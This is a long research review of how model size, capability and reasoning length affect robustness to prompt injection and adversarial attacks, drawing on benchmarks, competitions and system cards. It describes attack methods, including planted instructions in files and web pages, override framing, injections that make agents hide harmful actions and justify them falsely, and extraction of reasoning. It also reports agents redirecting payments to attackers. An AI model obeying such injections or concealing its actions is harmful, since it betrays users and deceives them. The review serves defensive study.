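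Results conflict on which models become more robust to a strong attack after training on a weak one. In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that training on RandomToken protected only the larger models against GCG. In the later paper, the smaller models benefited, with attack success rates falling from above 95% to below 75%, while the larger ones gained little. The experiments covered different model sizes and attack strengths, so each result could be correct for its own setting, but neither supports a general rule about size.

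### The cost of attack and defence

Attackers can also spend more compute. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly as they ran attacks for longer, in both model families and both before and after adversarial training. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the attacker's compute, the curves roughly follow:

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

The left side is the odds that the attack succeeds, and a and b are fitted separately for each model and task. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 2^a. If a is 1 and the attack works 1% of the time, doubling the compute raises that to about 2%. A lower a means extra compute helps the attacker less. In most combinations of task and attack, a was lower for larger models, but there were exceptions. In the word-length task, for example, RandomToken gained more from extra compute against larger Pythia models.

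Before adversarial training, these attacks could reach a 50% success rate on the spam task with a millionth of the compute used to pretrain the targeted Pythia model. For the largest model, that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or roughly a minute on one modern data-centre GPU. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, attacks with the same amount of compute succeeded less than 10% of the time.

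Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on a single text, and how this grows with the compute the developer uses for adversarial training. If the attacker's compute A grows as D^s, where D is the developer's compute, then s = 1 means that the success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. At every model size, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for instance, and the developer quadrupled its compute, the attacker would only have to double theirs to keep the same success rate.

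At any given model size, attackers gain more from extra compute than defenders do. But as the models grew, attackers needed more compute to overcome any given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

That is a long extrapolation from models of at most 12 billion parameters. The value of s was even lower when the attacker put the string in a different place, as real attackers can. But more efficient methods of adversarial training exist and might improve the developer's position. A developer also trains a model once to protect every user, while these attackers had to start again for each text. An attacker who finds a string that works on many texts would avoid most of that repeated work.

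### From classifiers to agents

Classification let the researchers compare models of very different sizes, because all of them could do the task and each answer was clearly right or wrong. Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of ordinary emails correctly. The results also apply fairly directly to the classifiers that companies use as moderation filters and external safeguards.

These results apply less well to agents. Unlike a gibberish string, an injected instruction is usually a request the model understands. None of the classification tasks required a model to work out whose instructions to follow, and a classifier that outputs one of two labels can't carry out an attacker's plan or warn a user. Larger models were also barely better at the spam task itself, with the largest Pythia model scoring only one percentage point higher than the smallest on ordinary emails. If larger agents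 become more vulnerable because they are better at completing the attacker's task, these experiments would not detect it.

Two newer studies tested instructions hidden in text, which is closer to what an agent faces. Yin and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on ranking search results. One attack was an instruction to choose the attacker's document. The other redefined relevance so that the document would qualify. The table gives the attacks' success rates when a model chose between two documents, one of which ended with the injected text.

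| Model | Told to choose the document | Relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% |

Gemma-3 became more vulnerable to the direct instruction at every step up in size. This is the clearest evidence so far that larger models can be easier to manipulate. The attack's low success rate on the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, may reflect the model's weakness at the task. When Yin and colleagues had it re-rank full lists of search results with no attack, it often failed to produce valid output and did much worse than a simple keyword search. But even without that model, the attack's success rate rises with size from 61.2% to 99.1%.

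Qwen3 doesn't follow the same pattern. The smallest model was the most vulnerable to the direct instruction, but all five were so vulnerable that their order hardly matters. Differences were much larger under the other attack. Vulnerability fell from 75.3% in the smallest model to 3.3% in the next smallest, then rose to 98.2% at 14 billion parameters.

Yin and colleagues also measured how much the attacks damaged a full set of search results, by planting text in every irrelevant document. Averaged over the attacks, nDCG@10, which scores the top ten results from 0 to 1, fell by 0.30 for Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.47 for Qwen3-32B. They conclude that the attacks harm larger models more. The larger model lost more because it started with better results (0.72, compared with 0.55 for the smaller one). After the attacks, the smaller model averaged 0.25 and the larger one 0.24, so choosing the smaller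 model would give little advantage under attack and worse results otherwise.

*Readable Before Actionable* compared model sizes using 480 synthetic prompts, built from 40 injected instructions framed in several ways. Attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded 32.1% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 37.5% at 1.5 billion, 37.1% at 3 billion, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The smallest model completed only 75% of the ordinary tasks, so its lower rate may also partly reflect limited ability.

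The drop between the two largest models could easily be due to chance. If each rate came from 480 independent prompts, its standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, and the 4.5-point difference would be only about 1.4 times its own standard error. The prompts reuse the same 40 instructions, so they are not independent. Compressing the 14-billion-parameter model may also have changed its behaviour.

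### Why the curves can change direction

Even without noise, robustness may not change steadily with model size. A model has to understand an injected instruction before it can follow it, and understanding usually improves with size. Larger models may also get better at sticking to the original task. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the model understands multiplied by the share of those that it follows. Suppose a small model understands 30% of attacks and follows 90% of those, a medium one understands 90% and follows 60%, and a large one understands 99% and follows 30%. The success rates are 27%, 54% and about 30%, so vulnerability rises and then falls even though both abilities improve with each increase in size. Comparing only the two smaller models would suggest that size makes models easier to manipulate, while comparing only the two larger ones would suggest the opposite.

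This could explain why Qwen2.5's rate peaked at 7 billion parameters, if the peak is real. It can't explain why Qwen3's rate fell and then rose when the attack redefined relevance. The smallest model may have favoured almost any document that contained an unusual instruction, while only the larger ones could apply a new definition of relevance. Putting harmless text of the same length into the documents would help test this explanation. Performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize's prompt-injection task also improved with size before it got worse.

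Models in one family can also differ in more than size. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on about 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion, though Alibaba's Qwen team has not published the exact figures. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, but each size comes from a single pretraining run, so unusual fragility that arose by chance looks the same on a graph as an effect of size.

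## How robustness and capability compare across deployed models

Released models include the most capable ones, which controlled size comparisons leave out. But they also differ in training, release date and the software around them. Two large studies have compared robustness with capability across many developers' models, and Anthropic's system cards cover its own models through 2026.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

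The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 covered agents that call tools such as shopping or home-automation services, 15 covered agents that write code, and 8 covered agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each participant saw the 13 models under random false names, so a model's reputation couldn't attract or deter attackers. The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters around their models.

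Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues measured capability by scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These scores had a correlation of −0.31 with the attack success rate, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if the two were unrelated. With only 13 models, the competition data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, so greater capability could make models much harder to attack or slightly easier.

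Within families, the more capable models were more robust. The rate was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and Haiku was the only one of the three run with extended reasoning. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier, but it belongs to a newer generation.

Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against the similarly capable Kimi K2. This gap is the main example against the idea that more capable models are harder to manipulate, but it partly reflects a difference in testing. Kimi K2 can't read images, so it wasn't tested on the computer-use scenarios, where attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have the highest attack success rate of any model, but by a much smaller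 margin.

Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. To compare the models on equal terms, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all of them. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model in this test. The order was much the same as before, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer last.

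The reruns also bear on whether new skills create new weaknesses. If they did, some attacks should work only on strong models, as the encoded requests did with GPT-4. But the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. So most of what defeated the strongest model in this competition was not peculiar to strong models. (All 13 could read and act on ordinary instructions, so the comparison has no equivalent of a model too weak to understand the attack.)

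Dziemian and colleagues note that an earlier competition, Agent Red Teaming, also suggested that robustness depends on the training recipe rather than capability. That competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tested agents that use tools and did not require attacks to stay hidden. Several researchers worked on both competitions, so their results are not fully independent.

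### Harmful actions and concealed actions

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges, one for the harmful action and one for the agent's reply to the user. If an agent ran a planted command but hinted in its reply that the command came from a comment in a file, the second judge would give it a score in the middle of the range, and the attack would fail. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false justification for what it had done.

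Dziemian and colleagues also report the two judgements separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the second judge found that about 53% of those actions stayed hidden. Multiplying these percentages gives the overall rate of 8.5%. For the Claude models, dividing the overall rate by the share of actions that stayed hidden gives only a rough rate of harmful actions, because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one judge.

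| Model | Overall success rate | Share of harmful actions that stayed hidden | Approximate rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

From Haiku to Opus, the overall rate falls by a factor of 2.6. The rate of harmful actions falls by a factor of about 1.5, and the share of those actions that stayed hidden falls by a factor of about 1.8. More than half of Opus's advantage over Haiku therefore comes from its replies, and the three Claude models differ less in susceptibility than in their overall rates.

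This doesn't show that Opus noticed more of the attacks. The researchers classified about 44% of attempts as telling the agent to act silently. An injection often tells the agent both to take an action and to hide it, and a model can follow the first instruction without following the second. An agent may also mention an action because it is listing everything it did.

These figures also depend on which attacks people chose to submit. Someone who had just seen the agent disclose a harmful action had little reason to submit that attack for judging. Harmful actions were therefore probably more common than the table shows, and the share that stayed hidden was probably smaller.

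Among Amazon's models, by contrast, the more robust one hid a larger share of its harmful actions. Nova 2 Lite hid 37.8%, while Nova 1 Premier, which was less robust overall, hid 33.2%. The most robust models in the competition hid between 24% and 46%, with no consistent pattern across developers.

### INFUSE

*INFUSE* tests 19 models against a fixed set of 56 attacks instead of human attackers. All the models use the same agent software, which lets them run one command at a time in a terminal. The 40 tasks include fixing a bug and installing a program's dependencies. Each attacked run has one of the attacks planted in files, settings or program output that the agent is likely to read. A language model judges whether the attack influenced what the agent did. Separately, a program looks for concrete traces, such as an uploaded file or a changed credential.

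On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to the judge and 15.4% according to the program. The judge's rates range from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A spending limit cut Sonnet's runs short, so its low rate is not a sign of robustness. GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the next lowest rate, at 8.4% each.

The correlation between the judge's rate and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, is −0.28, close to the Arena's figure. But it covers only 16 of the models. It leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which tied with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the most tasks completed when not under attack (92.5% each).

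That completion rate is arguably a better measure of capability because it comes from the same work in the same software. *INFUSE* reports it for 18 models. Its correlation with the judge's attack success rate is close to zero, at about +0.07. Its correlation with the program's rate is about +0.46, so agents that were better at the work also tended to leave behind the result the attacker wanted more often.

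The judge's score counts any agent that starts on the attacker's goal, even if it fails, while the program's score usually counts only agents that finish. A more able agent will finish more of whatever it starts, which is the trade-off that *Silent Egress* describes. More able agents also write more files and run more commands, which could cause more false detections, because the researchers found that ordinary actions sometimes matched the program's evidence of an attack. With 18 models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.46 would also arise about 6% of the time if there were no real relationship.

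The choice of score also affects comparisons between individual models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate fell by about half according to the judge, from 26.3% to 12.6%, but only from 25.8% to 19.6% by the program's count.

Attack success correlated more closely with the average length of a model's unattacked runs (about +0.50 across models). Within models, the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero, so greater exposure to planted text in longer runs probably doesn't explain the pattern. Models that explore widely before acting may also be more likely to adopt what they find, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

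Explicit refusals were rare, at most 1.0% of runs for any model, but this figure can miss attacks that the models noticed. The judge looked mainly for agents that declined to continue the task, and it counted an agent that flagged an injection and carried on as "not compromised". Human reviewers labelled 211 sampled runs clearly enough to compare with the judge. The agent had complied in 60, seemed unaffected in 117, and had recognised and rejected the injection in 34. The sample deliberately included extra runs on which automated judges disagreed, so 34 in 211 isn't a general rate, though it is far above 1%.

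In an earlier version of the data, 98 of 100 refusals left the user's task undone. Some of those agents refused because they believed a fake error message or business rule planted by the attacker, so the refusal was what the attacker wanted. In 14 runs, 13 of them from Sonnet 4.6, the agent explicitly identified an injection, and the user's task failed in all 14. Sonnet's spending limit may explain some of those failures.

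### How much depends on the set-up

*INFUSE* tests every model with the same agent software, but not with the same attacks. The number of attacked runs ranges from 94 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1,977 for Gemma 3 12B, and the runs cover different combinations of task and attack. The judge also missed 24 of the 60 compromises that people found in the sample, although using three judges from different companies brought the verdicts much closer to the human ones.

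Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the software the model runs in. The researchers repeated 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had led to a compromise, this time in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 22.4% led to a compromise again. Some of the others would have failed in the original software too, because an attack that works once often fails on a second try. But the models that were most vulnerable in the original software were not always the ones on which the most attacks carried over, so the ranking might change from one product to another.

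A few extra sentences in the prompt can also make more difference than the choice of model. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to attack on them, telling five models to follow only the original request cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. This drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the main results, excluding Sonnet 4.6.

The benchmark also comes close to isolating the effect of the training recipe, because it includes Meta's SecAlign models, which are versions of Llama with further training to resist injections. Attacks succeeded on 25.8% of runs with the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama and 11.5% with its SecAlign version. At 70 billion parameters, the rate fell from 29.6% to 7.8%. These drops are too large to be chance. The larger model was slightly more vulnerable than the smaller one before this training and slightly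 less vulnerable after it. That pattern would fit the idea that capability helps a model learn to defend itself, but the differences between the two sizes are small enough to be chance.

Resistance to a fixed list of attacks did not fully carry over to human attackers. Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks from the Arena, which included 217 against the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model and 44 against Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign faced fewer scenarios. They took at most nine attacks from any one scenario, so people must have succeeded against SecAlign in at least 25 scenarios.

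### Successive Claude models

Comparing one developer's models over time reduces the effect of differences between companies. Anthropic publishes prompt injection results for each major Claude release, but the tests have changed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

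TechFeed reports that Claude models had nearly saturated this benchmark by the time of Opus 5, so Anthropic replaced it. The replacement is the set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.1%. Anthropic built it with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. On the new set, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5.

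Opus 4.5's 4.7% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different attacks, so they aren't directly comparable. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared fairly because they faced the same attacks, but the comparison doesn't show why Opus 5 did better. Companies have had good material to train on, since the organisers of the Arena gave each company the successful attacks on its own models afterwards.

Attackers who adapt to the model are a harder test. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These rates look like 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. A similar test of Opus 5 had 14 scenarios, and attackers succeeded in only one. If the scenarios are the same, that is a very large improvement in about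 five months.

The results on coding tasks are harder to interpret. None of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without safeguards. For the newer Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt success rate of 7.03% with reasoning on, or 2.09% with safeguards. The rate for Opus 5, which came later, was 0.56% without safeguards. The published percentages alone don't show whether Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.6 or whether Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, became stronger between the two releases.

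### The browser test

The clearest example of a more capable model being less robust comes from a test of browser agents. Professional attackers targeted the agents in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 reports that, without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. Attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5, even though it is the much more capable model.

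According to Anthropic's June system card, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. But it failed almost a third of the time on another injection test.

The 29.7% is also close to the 31% before safeguards that VentureBeat reported for the earlier Opus 4.8, and Anthropic describes the two models as broadly comparable in resisting attacks. Sonnet 5 is the exception. The most likely reason seems to be something specific to browsing, such as training on attacks embedded in web pages, but Anthropic hasn't published enough about the models' training to confirm that. Whatever the reason, most of the problem was evidently fixable in a weaker model.

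Greater capability did not prevent a fix either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across the 129 scenarios. Opus 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, so their results fit the view that capability helps, but the results for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 contradict it, so comparing only one pair would be misleading.

### The newest models

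Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. But Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak spot as text that users paste into the conversation.

Instruction-hierarchy training could leave this kind of gap because pasted text arrives inside the user's own message and so carries the user's authority. If this is the cause, users who copy a web page's text into the chat can lose much of the protection that models have gained against manipulation by web pages.

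Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models that Anthropic tested as agents. Those requests come from the user, so they are misuse rather than injection. The same model was among the best at ignoring instructions hidden by third parties, which is a good reason not to treat a model's robustness as a single quantity.

Recent gains in robustness have reached small models as well. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Such a large improvement in a cheap model suggests that developers can make models more robust through better training without first building a larger one, although Haiku 5.5 is presumably more capable than its predecessor too.

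Google's models have also improved with each generation. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro a little, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks had been selected for working on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for working on Gemini 3 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks would still have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test doesn't show how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist hundreds of people looking for its own weaknesses.

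Most existing robustness tests may be too easy for Gemini 4. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, sets agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in showing that models remain vulnerable, but OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Once attacks in a test almost never succeed against several models, its results can't be used to tell which of those models is more robust, or whether the more capable ones have any advantage.

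## Whether longer reasoning protects a model

A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without retraining it or making it larger. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, before it answers or acts, and more steps usually improve its results on hard problems. Running the same model with different amounts of reasoning therefore shows how extra capability affects robustness.

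Reasoning might help because it gives the model time to check where an instruction came from and whether the user asked for anything like it. It might also hurt, because each extra step is another chance to rationalise following the planted instruction, for example by concluding that the user must have written it.

### OpenAI's experiments

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much reasoning they requested and did not train the models against the attacks. Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the prompt told the model to solve a maths problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7.

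One attack filled the prompt with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used an AI attacker that had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. Both attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but for any fixed effort the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers also optimised the numerical vectors that represent text inside the network, which ordinary users can't do. This attack was harder to resist, but more reasoning still helped on nearly every task. When they planted instructions in web pages to make the model output a particular word, extra reasoning cut the success rate to zero in most settings.

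A little more reasoning sometimes raised the attack's success rate at first, because with very little reasoning the models often failed to multiply the answer by 7 even when the attack had steered them towards it.

Longer reasoning gave the models much less protection against requests for harmful information. It improved their resistance to a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but an AI attacker that could rewrite the requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to ambiguous requests rather than weak robustness. The attacker usually removed the obvious harmful intent, and the models' policies may have allowed an answer to what remained.

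Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This second test is somewhat biased in favour of longer reasoning, because the prompts tried at the lowest level had all succeeded at higher levels, while those tried at the highest had succeeded only at lower ones.

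Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. A "think less" attack made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which made it easier to manipulate, though the attack worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and think the models got stuck in unproductive loops. But difficult cases might cause both the long reasoning and the failures, so this doesn't show that stopping the models earlier would have prevented the failures.

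According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model must be able to tell the parts of its input apart and know a rule for what to do when they conflict, and reasoning can't provide either. Longer reasoning only helps the model apply that rule to an unfamiliar case. It can't help an agent determine whether an approval in an email is genuine if the agent has no way to check. One transcript in the paper opens with the model reviewing the conversation against OpenAI's policies, which suggests that OpenAI had already trained it to use its reasoning this way. A model without that training might gain less from longer reasoning.

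### Attackers who can see or steer the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off at the limit and prompting it to continue if it stopped early. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest length and about 75% at the longest. The rate at which it protected a secret contained in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any model.

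OpenAI's result therefore extends to smaller models, but the prompts told those models not to follow instructions in the data. Some of the gain may also come from no longer cutting their reasoning short, since a model trained to reason at length may behave oddly when it has to answer after 100 tokens.

These results are based only on the final answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide their models' reasoning, but anyone running an open model can read it. When Wu and colleagues instead checked the reasoning for the planted instruction or the secret, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, robustness to injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

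They explain this with the same arithmetic as for repeated attacks. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p at one in 10,000, that chance is at least about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. But a longer text always contains at least as many secrets as its opening, so more reasoning could never have improved robustness on this measure, and only the size of the drop in robustness is informative.

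Whether the fall matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, and detailed harmful instructions there may be as useful to the attacker as they would be in the answer. For prompt injection, Wu and colleagues say the fall is less of a concern in practice, because the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does. A model can consider a planted instruction in its reasoning and then reject it.

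Hiding the reasoning does not fully protect a model. Some models call tools while they reason, so an attacker who can steer the reasoning may cause harm before the model answers. In a simulation of such attacks, the robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This is only a proof of concept, because the models tested had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, and a model that stops after 100 tokens has little room to call any. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

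### Claude models with thinking on and off

Anthropic has tested several models with their reasoning, which it calls "thinking", turned on and off. The table gives attack success rates per attempt without prompt injection probes. The Opus 4.8 figures come from the July system card for Opus 5. The others come from the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, which corrects an error in the thinking settings of earlier tests of Claude 5 models.

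| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 40.30% | 19.47% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 4.86% | 2.25% |
| Opus 5, coding | 3.61% | 2.68% |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 84.94% | 90.93% |
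| Opus 5, computer use | 3.57% | 0.18% |

With thinking on, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks clearly better on coding tasks, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack also fell, from 38 to 23 out of 40. Thinking made little difference in computer use. On browser tasks, the attack success rate rose by more than three quarters with thinking on, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 60 to 81 out of 129.

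That rise is too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Anthropic ran the browser test in its Claude Cowork product, where users can't switch thinking off, according to the September card. Some setting evidently differed between the two July runs, but it may not have been simply whether thinking was on.

Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison on coding. In the September tests, a classifier could redirect requests that looked related to hacking to the older Opus 4.8. In the standard coding test, this never happened to Sonnet 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests. Opus 5's coding results therefore mix answers from two models, which helps explain why they are worse than the July figures.

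Thinking halved the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with all 40 without thinking, so thinking would offer little protection against someone who could try 200 times. In the standard coding test, thinking appeared to do harm, but the difference was small: about 24 successes in 8,000 attempts with thinking and 12 without. Thinking also halved the success rate in computer use, but with the probes switched on, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded slightly less often without thinking (1.04%) than with it (1.46%).

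The largest relative improvement is Opus 5's in computer use, where successful attacks fell from about 100 in 2,800 attempts without thinking to five with it. Those successes came from only four scenarios without thinking and one with it, so the size of the effect could be very different on other tasks.

### When an agent decides to follow an injection

An attack success rate doesn't show whether an agent was going to obey as soon as it read the injection or came to that decision while reasoning. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, separated these possibilities by rerunning agents from the same point. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, office and travel tasks:

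1. They replayed a recorded task exactly up to the step where the agent first sees the planted instruction.
2. From there, they let the agent finish the task several times, usually eight times without thinking and four with it.
3. They compared how much the outcomes varied between starting points with how much they varied among runs from the same one.

If p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from starting point s, and ȳ is the overall rate of obedience, the share of the variation already fixed when the agent reads the injection is:

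V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Suppose an agent obeys half the time overall. If it always obeys from five of ten starting points and never from the other five, V is 1, and the later reasoning does not affect the outcome. If it obeys half the time from every starting point, V is 0.

| Agent and tasks | Success rate, thinking off | Success rate, thinking on | V, off | V, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four | 42% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
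| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Without thinking, the outcome for Qwen3-8B was almost settled once it had read the injection, but with thinking, more than a third of the variation in outcomes arose afterwards. Thinking was also associated with more variation arising after the injection for the other agents, although the difference for Gemini could be due to chance.

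To see how the agent decided, Jia and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning off partway through and had the agent continue from that point several times. In the banking tasks, they used starting points from which the agent had obeyed the planted instruction in some runs and resisted it in others. The first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variation in outcome that remained after the agent had read the instruction, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. Halfway through its reasoning in one run, the agent was treating the planted instruction as a note from the user but was still wavering. In that run and all four continuations, it redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker. Reasoning could be harmful if it leads a model to rationalise a planted instruction in this way.

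The wording of the attack also mattered. In banking, thinking lowered V by 0.25 when the injection was written as a message from the user, which was the default. It lowered V by only 0.06 when the injection openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, though the agent reasoned for about as long. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent deliberates when it seems to have two legitimate requests from the same person, but they haven't tested this explanation directly. If they are right, this would help explain why OpenAI's results were more favourable, since its maths prompts marked exactly which text to ignore.

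The reason thinking helped the Qwen3 models and harmed the other two is less clear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, because they can apply their rules to attacks that resemble their training data. It reports that model size does not explain the pattern. But Jia and colleagues' results don't fit this proposal if a low attack success rate without thinking means a model is robust. Nemotron had the lowest rate and thinking harmed it most, while Qwen3-14B had the highest and gained most. Nemotron's 6% could, however, partly reflect difficulty with the tasks rather than resistance. All the agents in the table continued from histories that Qwen3-8B had written without thinking, and all are small or older models. The results may therefore not predict what thinking does for current models.

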